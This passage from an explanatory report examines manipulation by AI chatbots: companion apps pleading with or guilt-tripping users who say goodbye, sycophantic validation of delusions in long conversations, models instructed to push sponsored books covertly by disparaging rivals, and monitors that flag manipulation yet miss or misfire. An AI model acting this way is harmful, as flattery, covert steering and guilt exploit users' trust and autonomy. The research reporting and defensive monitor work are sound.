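The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids an OpenAI model to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts psychological manipulation as one form of steering. This wording fits the goodnight message badly, because any agenda behind the message belongs to the app's maker. The rule that models may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness" fits much better. In one answer that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant tells a lonely user that talking to them makes it "so happy".

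OpenAI rules out any relationship between the model and a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. If a user talks about dropping all her friends, the model should suggest that she tell them how she feels, and must not present itself as the easier option. Askell and colleagues are more relaxed about reliance itself and ask whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other sources of support.

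Both companies leave personal decisions to the user. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI marks the answer "Honestly? Yes." as a violation and prefers a reply that helps the user work out what has changed. Askell and colleagues also worry that one model nudging millions of people towards its own views could affect a whole society.

For companion apps, the most important difference may be which protections a business customer can switch off. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business customer cannot have Claude manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each of the company's rules has a level of authority. Neither users nor business customers can override the rule on protecting a user's real-world ties, which is at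 the top level, but an explicit instruction can replace the rule against sycophancy, which is a default. The maker of a companion app could therefore ask for a character who praises every poem a user writes, but not for one who tells users that their friends will never understand them.

The Model Spec also includes a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, which usage policies mostly lack. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders would find this hard to check because the evidence is in the company's training records.

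OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users aged 13 to 17, which the American Psychological Association had reviewed in draft. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. It should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay and body image, and when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about something unsafe. These protections work only if ChatGPT applies them to the right accounts.

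### Testing before release

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company still released the flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI says its models can depart from the document because training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite of an old one, and because no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

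After the rollback, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before releases. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about GPT-4o could have stopped the update.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report how closely OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of that improvement is an artefact, because they judged older models by OpenAI's newer rules. The grader also received the highest score, 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the tests weight trivial and dangerous lapses equally. The scenarios are also simple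 and everyday, with none of the long conversations that people have with companion apps.

Such figures are still more useful than a specification alone. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report both how they make their models follow the specification and how well the models follow it. The high-stakes cases Chan names include users' delusions and conversations with children.

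### Long conversations and delusions

A model may behave well for the first ten minutes of a conversation and worse after three hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where parts of the safety training could degrade. One likely reason is that the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed with someone forty times, it is more likely to agree again. The system prompt also makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Developers who trained and tested the model mainly on short exchanges will have had little chance to see or correct this.

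The user changes as well. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot repeatedly validates a person's views, in answers that feel authoritative and empathetic, without the pushback another person would give. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it fits what Cheng and colleagues saw after only eight rounds.

Suppose a man who has been sleeping badly asks a chatbot whether the same number turning up repeatedly on his receipts means anything. The chatbot calls this intriguing. He brings more receipts, and each reply goes only slightly further than the one before, until two hundred messages later the chatbot is helping him work out who is sending him the signal.

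For such cases, OpenAI tells its models to acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming unfounded beliefs. In one example, a user thinks television newscasters can read his thoughts. The model should ask whether he has ever had a thought the newscasters didn't mention, rather than call the match between his thoughts and the news "uncanny" and ask which channels do it most. If he is distressed, the model should suggest that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts.

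Anthropic's researchers rated Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The scale for beliefs runs from accurate information, through sycophancy and the validation of questionable beliefs, to confirming delusions or inventing facts. The researchers also recorded circumstances that make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to Claude or an acute crisis. They rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as severe, but for a product that handles millions of conversations a day, that could still mean thousands of severe cases daily. They could see only the text, so they measured the potential for harm and not what happened to the person afterwards.

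OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but the company chose both the conversations and the standard for reliability. Comparing real users' long and short conversations would not settle how much length matters either, because people with delusions may write more. A cleaner test would give a model the same worrying message at the fifth turn and at the hundredth, and compare the replies.

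Developers can also train directly on long conversations. The reply to reward is often one that contradicts what the model said earlier, such as telling the man with the receipts that it was wrong to encourage him. Training that mainly teaches a model to be consistent and agreeable will include few such replies unless developers add them.

### Warmth without agreement

Many users do not want a sterner chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the warmer model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some of them probably missed the flattery. But a model trained to challenge people could easily hurt a user who writes to it because her mother has died and who is not asking for an assessment of how she is coping.

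Warmth is different from agreement, though, and Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately. In their first experiment, whether the reply endorsed people's actions affected how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, while a friendly tone made no significant difference to either. Making a model colder would therefore annoy users without protecting their judgement. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and OpenAI likewise wants politeness without white lies. This is harder to train than to write down, since users' ratings may reward a kind tone and an agreeable verdict together.

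Candour includes telling a user she has behaved well when she has. The critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to find the user's conduct unjustified whatever she had done, which would make it as poor an adviser as the flattering one.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels incredible and closer to "universal truths", and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the chatbot lists no flights and suggests resting and talking to a professional or a loved one. If the user is manic, this may prevent a great deal of harm. If the user is just excited and can afford the trip, the chatbot has withheld a search the user could do in a minute. It could instead express concern and list only refundable tickets. That would respect the user's choice, but it would also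 help someone in a manic episode make the trip.

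## Product features that keep people talking, and features that let them stop

When a user types that she is going to bed, anything the app then does to keep her talking goes against a wish she has just expressed, so goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation. Most people close the app without saying goodbye, but *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the people most absorbed in a chat seem the most likely to say they are leaving.

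### Two hundred goodbyes per app

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges of small talk, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, starting afresh each time, and two people sorted the replies. The abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real and no user was trying to leave.

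PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Across those five apps, the share was 37.4%. An earlier version of the paper reported 43%. The revised version contains no explanation for the change and still has "nearly half" in its closing discussion, but its count of 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 supports the lower figure. The 37.4% excludes Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

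Flourish focuses on mental health, operates as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave, so other companies could build one that does too. Because Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways, the result doesn't show which decision made the difference. Advertising can't be the whole explanation, because Chai carried ads and still pleaded less than half as often as Replika, which carried none.

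De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, at 34%, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was hurting the companion by abandoning it (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something they would miss (16%), or described holding them back, for instance by grabbing their arm (13%). In 3%, the chatbot ignored the goodbye. The figures add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

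The apps did all this after four exchanges with a new user. They pleaded by default, and the audit doesn't show whether they plead more with someone who has been talking to them for two years.

### Why people stayed

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. The software then told participants to choose and send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on how the tactics can hurt a company.

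| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim of emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye, sounds more dramatic than it was because the baseline was about one message for every four people. The hint also had a built-in advantage, since Jessie said there was one more thing to say and anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back.

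Participants then rated how they had felt when the reply appeared. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five tactics, but not for extra time, which would fit people sending a quick objection and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at around 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

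Some people also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

These participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Someone who has to be up at six has a better reason to leave and may be harder to keep in the conversation. But nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes, and guilt may well matter more to a user who has confided in the same character for years. The experiment is good evidence that a single line of text can delay an exit, but it gives little indication of how long such a line would delay the most attached users.

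### What it costs the company

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three benefit when people use the app more often and for longer. Advertising benefits most directly, since each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. A subscriber pays the same however long she uses the app, and longer use costs the company more to serve, but the company may still want her to form a habit because that makes her more likely to renew. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)*, the legal scholar Claire Boine discusses how apps that are free to start can foster dependency.

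In the experiment, the hint added 82 seconds to a neutral goodbye. If it had the same effect on a million real goodbyes in a day, the app would gain about 23,000 hours of use.

Manipulation could still hurt a company if it drove customers away. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented company's app and asking what they would do. Restraint and claims of neglect did badly on every measure, making people more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally liable. Participants in the earlier experiment had complained on Reddit, unprompted, that Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive".

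The hint kept people longest without doing this damage, and their intention to quit was about the same as after the neutral reply. A company that compared these replies on both session length and cancellations would drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint. Concern for its reputation would make the product less obnoxious and possibly more effective at keeping people from leaving.

In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. When asked directly, however, participants in his own study rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though it didn't make them want to leave the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a talk summary with the same title as the paper, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the app if they perceive a manipulative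 intent.

All the evidence on lost trust comes from people imagining themselves as customers. Cancellation records, which the companies already have, would be far better evidence.

### Thirty-seven dark patterns

A product can keep people talking at many points in a conversation, not only when they say goodbye. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 dark patterns in five groups.

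| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promises not to tell anyone a user's secret, although people at the company may be able to read the chat |
| Informationally misleading design | Replika introduces itself as a companion that "truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion discusses what it liked about a film it has "watched" |
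| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika advertises that millions have met their "AI soulmates", while smaller print gives 10 million as the number of people who have joined |

Joshi and colleagues started from patterns that researchers had already named in websites, games and other products, and asked how each might appear in a chatbot. Their list is a useful checklist for designers, but it doesn't show how common each pattern is. Some of the patterns are only possibilities. For example, the team had not seen a chatbot charge users to avoid losing something they already had, and had no evidence of companies deliberately targeting people at vulnerable moments.

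The definition is also broad. It covers unintended outputs, including factual errors, and features that many users enjoy. In one example, a user asks about furniture and gets questions back about the room's dimensions and the budget. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a way of drawing out personal data, though they grant that such questions can be helpful. But it is hard to recommend a sofa without knowing the size of the room. They are more convincing when they say that making users feel guilty for leaving is objectionable by itself, while other features become objectionable in combination, as when a user wants an attachment and the company uses it to sell her things.

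### Memory and deletion

When a chatbot remembers past conversations, a grieving user doesn't have to explain again that her mother has died. But the chatbot can also use what it remembers to tailor a plea for her to stay. An example in the taxonomy is a chatbot that brings up a user's past remarks about loneliness to keep her talking.

A company can let a chatbot use personal details in ordinary conversation without letting it use them to keep a user talking or sell to her. When a classifier recognises a goodbye, or when the app is about to offer an upgrade, the software can withhold personal notes from the model, such as those about her living alone or her mother. Joshi and colleagues recommend asking users to opt in before a product uses their data for personalisation or training, and letting them review, restrict, export and delete what it holds.

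Deletion also needs careful design. A researcher reportedly lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's data consent option, because the change also erased the chat history. A privacy choice should not have had that consequence. A confirmation screen can prevent such accidents, but it can easily be used to make users feel guilty about leaving. "This will erase 214 conversations. Download them first?" gives the user information she needs, while "Are you sure you want to leave Mia?" pressures her to stay, as the goodnight message did.

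### Messages nobody asked for

In the goodnight example, the app sent a notification ten minutes after the plea. De Freitas and colleagues recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so their figures leave out anything an app sent later. An app could pass their audit by replying politely to a goodbye and still send the user a notification at midnight.

Daily rewards also encourage people to keep talking. Replika's users can spend theirs on clothes for the companion or furniture for its room, and skipping a day breaks the streak. Joshi and colleagues don't object to all game-like features, but they want users to be able to opt out and to know what the rewards are for.

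The protective alternative is to send no re-engagement messages unless the user has asked for them. A person who wants a reminder at eight to take her tablets can still have one. Otherwise, after she says goodbye, the companion sends nothing until she comes back. A tester can easily check this by saying goodnight and leaving the phone on overnight.

### Hooks and clean exits

General chatbots prolong conversations in gentler ways. Joshi and colleagues observe that Claude and ChatGPT frequently end an answer with a question or a suggested next step. ChatGPT has also used teasers, such as offering to tell the user "what it is" if she wants to know. They compare this to infinite scrolling, where a social media feed never ends.

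A question is reasonable when the chatbot can't answer well without more information. A teaser leaves out the useful part of the answer, so the user has to send another message to get it. This creates the same gap in knowledge that kept people engaged in the Jessie experiment. Developers can train models to put the useful part in the first answer, and evaluators can check whether that answer is complete without another message.

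In a clean exit, the user says goodbye, the companion says goodbye, and the conversation ends. The companion doesn't have to be cold; the neutral reply in the experiment wished people a calm and peaceful day. But if a goodbye may signal a crisis, the product should check on the person before letting the conversation end.

### Paid intimacy

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports De Freitas's earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A company can charge for parts of that relationship. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he could not open. The character then told him that maybe someday "we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

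The offer was manipulative because it came from the character in the middle of a romance, and it presented payment as a step the couple would take together. Charging for pictures is otherwise ordinary commerce. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies keep the user's bond with the chatbot out of every sales message and disclose what each tier includes before anyone signs up. A practical way to do both is to sell only through the interface, where users who want pictures can find them on a price list, and to have the character never mention money.

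### Break reminders and session limits

ChatGPT shows some users a pop-up suggesting a break after a long stretch of use. In the version that Joshi and colleagues examined, a large black button was labeled "Keep chatting". The option to stop was small text with no visible button, and its label, "This was helpful", didn't make clear what it would do. Their taxonomy therefore lists the pop-up as an example of a dark pattern, even though it was meant to protect users. They judged only the design and did not measure how many people took the break. Two buttons of equal size, one of them labeled "End chat", would remove their objection.

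They also recommend showing people simple summaries of how long and how often they use the product, and giving them tools to manage that time. A user can look at a summary when she is not in the middle of a conversation. She may have good reason to press "Keep chatting" at half past one in the morning, but feel differently about the week's late nights when she sees them on a chart on Sunday afternoon.

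A session limit goes further, because it ends the conversation even if the user wants to continue. It is easiest to justify when she sets it herself, for instance by deciding at noon that the app should close at midnight. A limit that the company imposes on every adult raises the same worry about paternalism as the withheld flight to Iceland, and it could cut someone off while they are telling the chatbot about an assault. A decent version would warn the user in advance, let the current exchange finish, save the conversation and make an exception for a crisis.

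Whether limits would do people any good depends on whether long use harms them.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

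On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, neither change is strong evidence of what chatbots do. A holiday or a change of season could have caused both.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, though the differences were small. People assigned personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment weakens the result because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot, which was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day may therefore match unusually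 keen text users with ordinary voice users.

Among the trial's heaviest users, those given the neutral voice socialised less than those using text and showed more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. This gives little support to the idea that designers could protect people by making a chatbot sound less human.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and scored higher on both dependence and problematic use, even after accounting for each person's starting scores. This finding alone does not show that session limits would help.

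But the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, while the participants decided how long to talk. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer friends and starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every evening. He would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had helped him, and the researchers could not identify the cause from his score before the breakup. Loneliness could also lead to longer chats, which in turn could leave less time for friends.

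The participants were not typical of companion app users either. Their average age was 40, most had never used a companion chatbot, and they averaged about five minutes of use a day. Those who had used companion chatbots before did become more dependent during the trial, but they may already have been inclined to when they joined. An earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week relieved loneliness.

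To test session limits, researchers would have to assign them at random. They could recruit people who already spend two hours a night with an AI companion, limit half of them to 45 minutes, and ask both groups a month later how lonely they were and how often they had seen friends. They would also need to ask the limited group what they had done with the other 75 minutes.

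## Telling users they are being influenced

People found Jessie's hint more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it didn't put them off the app. That is a bad sign for disclosure, which protects users only if what they learn changes what they do.

Each kind of notice depends on a different assumption about users. "You are talking to an AI" helps only if they don't know this or have forgotten it, and would be more careful if reminded. "This recommendation is sponsored" helps only if they can work out how far to discount paid advice. "This reply uses a pressure tactic" helps only if a tactic loses its effect once someone points it out, and it also requires software that can recognise the tactic.

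### "You are talking to an AI"

A notice that the user is talking to an AI is most useful to someone who has been misled, like the cognitively impaired man who set out to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was real. Most users of companion apps have not been misled. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users found their conversations emotionally significant even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

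Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the notice directly. They had 2,610 people discuss their own real disputes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the chat. The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

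Two other groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. One group's banner added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both groups trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who had seen no warning. The results do not rule out a small reduction, of up to a fifth of a standard deviation, in how right people thought they were. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which may be what persuades them.

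However, one banner in one short conversation is a weak test of the repeated reminders legislators have in mind. New York requires companion apps to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat the message at least every three hours, Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert*. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may fail or backfire, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder meant to weaken that attachment could strengthen it.

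Some evidence supports the first step. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw an AI as clearly non-human but similar to themselves in how it thinks had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of disclosing something deeply personal. This is a correlation, and people may also come to see an AI this way after confiding in it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress users and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thinking. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", and a reminder would draw attention to that thought. The two researchers infer these dangers from research on attachment and loneliness, and they call for studies of the reminders themselves. It is still unknown whether a notice every three hours weakens an attachment over several months, does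 nothing, or makes an isolated person feel worse.

Better timing would probably help. A three-hour timer could trigger the notice just as the woman with the companion app is writing about her mother's death. A designer could instead show the notice at the start of each session, delay later ones until the conversation is less painful, and train the model to answer truthfully whenever someone asks if it is human.

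### The sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether labels on advertisements still work when the advertisement is part of a conversation. In the study, 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so these were on average no better than the rest.

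Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model searched the catalogue and displayed the sponsored books first. In one chat group, it described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to take a sponsored book. One of those three groups received a warning in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

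Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The noticing score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average noticing score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
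| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a favoured book about 20% of the time. Instructing the model to persuade them roughly tripled that rate, and the five models did not differ significantly. Users of a real product would never see such an instruction. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people whom the model openly persuaded reported any steering. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

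The labels and warning nearly doubled the noticing score, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The sample was small, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, but even that would leave most of the effect in place. The labelled group also took part in a second study about two weeks later, so the comparison is not strictly randomised.

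Labelling a sponsored book does not remove the sales pitch. With or without labels, the models wrote about 65 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. When the book was labelled, they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The models also made the unsponsored books look worse. Salvi and colleagues compared the tactics in each conversation with the choice that followed. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was hedging, in which the model attached caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books, followed by describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way and then by tailoring the pitch to the user. Praise for the sponsored book did not predict the choice, but the models praised almost every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without praise to compare. The models also chose their tactics in response to each user, so the ranking shows only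 associations. Still, the results point to unfair treatment of the alternatives, which a label on the promoted item cannot reveal.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had produced genuine conviction. It is at least as likely that most people didn't care much, since about two-thirds in every group preferred the dollar. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and why, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. People who had seen labels throughout changed their minds as often as the rest, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

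### Separating advice from advertising

The same experiment roughly tested the alternative of removing the instruction to persuade. One version of the chat still put sponsored books first but described all of them neutrally. This lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, about six times as much as adding labels did.

Salvi and colleagues suggest going further and separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether, but they did not test this. The model that answers the user would receive no information about who has paid, and other software would show advertisements in a separate box. Without that information, the model couldn't favor a sponsored book by hedging about the others. An auditor could check the separation by swapping the sponsor and seeing whether the advice changes.

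Commercial interests can still influence the model's replies even when advertising is kept separate from them. A company could remove unprofitable products from the catalogue before the model searches it, or reward the model in training for replies that lead to sales, which would teach it to favour whatever makes money without anyone telling it to. Separation also costs the company money, because sales pitches built into replies work so well. Labels cost less and are still worth having, since people are entitled to know who paid, but they are a poor reason to allow built-in pitches.

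### The barking dog

Other researchers have built software that reads the conversation and warns the user as it goes along. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, put an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate model classifies each exchange, looking for five patterns from DarkBench, a benchmark of dark patterns in chatbots:

- sycophancy, here meaning hollow flattery
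- brand bias, or favouring one product
- anthropomorphisation, such as claiming to remember the smell of bread
- sneaking, which slips in a topic the user never raised
- harmful generation, or encouraging the user to disregard a risk

When the software finds a suspected pattern, the dog barks and the user sees the pattern and a question about the reply. The reply does not change.

The researchers tested this on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then prepare a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to use ten dark patterns across the two tasks. A control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing beforehand, and one of these also drafted a manipulative message as practice. The last two groups got the dog, one with a warning they could dismiss and the other with a chat that stayed locked until they typed an answer.

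The control group went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for people who saw the dismissible warning. The other groups fell between 59% and 63%, and only the dismissible warning was a statistically reliable improvement over the control. Making people write in the locked chat brought no visible benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that it was a mistake, because the locked chat did not differ reliably from the dismissible warning either.

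Participants would also score well on this measure if the barking had made them suspicious of everything. The choice of hotel is better evidence, because the chatbot promoted one that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those given the dismissible warning (about four people out of 30), though nobody had to pay for the room.

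The warnings changed what people chose but did not measurably help them notice the manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged one of the scripted patterns. The group that resisted best flagged 4.3% of the patterns, hardly more than the control group's 3.7%. A person may see no point in flagging a message when a dog has just barked, but this group didn't report more manipulation in the survey afterwards either. In the bookshop, by contrast, labels had helped people notice the steering without much changing what they chose. A company that tests a warning by asking users whether they spotted the manipulation could therefore keep one that has little effect on choices or discard one that works.

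### Naming the tactic and the motive

The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gives users far more information. Called DISARM, it covers 17 tactics, grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice they can't skip, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses a tactic. Clicking the tag highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be influencing the user and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how many replies were manipulative and what a healthier assistant would have done.

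In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. DISARM reduced the shift towards the chatbot's goal by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. People who had DISARM also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot's intentions as worse.

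About 40% of the messages from people using DISARM simply continued the conversation. Under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, while far more disputed its claims. A person could doubt the advice and still chat politely, much as people had done with Jessie.

Smith and colleagues based the 78% on beliefs and intentions and did not measure what people did with their money. The figure may also be inaccurate, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

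The other problem, which is more serious for anyone who wants to build this, is that DISARM did not detect anything. The manipulating chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface displayed them. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. The experiment shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but nobody yet knows how to produce such detailed warnings for an ordinary chatbot.

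### Who should run the monitor

The provider is best able to detect manipulation, since it can read the system prompt and any reasoning the model produces before it answers. But a provider that knows a reply is manipulative has no good reason to send it with a label when it can have the model write another one. Smith and colleagues likewise propose using such signals to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user.

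Warnings make more sense from an independent party, which can't change the model. But that party must read everything the user and the chatbot write. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The researchers therefore want the monitor to run on the user's own device, and they chose a model that anyone can download. Their prototype still ran on their own server, and the model has 70 billion parameters, far too many for a phone.

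A monitor can also be used to manipulate users. The dog changed people's choices without making them more aware of being steered, which makes it attractive to anyone with something to sell. A travel company could make its dog bark at rival hotels. The monitor could also learn which users are easiest to persuade. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that outsiders should audit the monitor as well as the chatbot.

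Even a monitor built in good faith makes mistakes. In the group with dismissible warnings, the software missed about one of the ten scripted patterns and flagged about four of the 18 other replies. Most of those four warnings were probably false, because human coders found almost no manipulation in such replies. Ordinary conversations probably contain far less manipulation than the test did. If one reply in 50 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 17 correct warnings and 220 false ones per 1,000 replies.

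A user who gets 13 false alarms for every real one will soon ignore them all. Before that, the false alarms may lead her to reject good advice, such as a suggestion that her sister would like to hear from her. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more manipulation, and she might take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the conversation is safe.

Smith and colleagues see a similar risk in accurate warnings, which may make people think it's safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. For serious cases, they suggest offering a way out, such as a different assistant or a source that isn't an AI. Their experiment couldn't show whether people would take it, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

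## Recognising children and people in crisis

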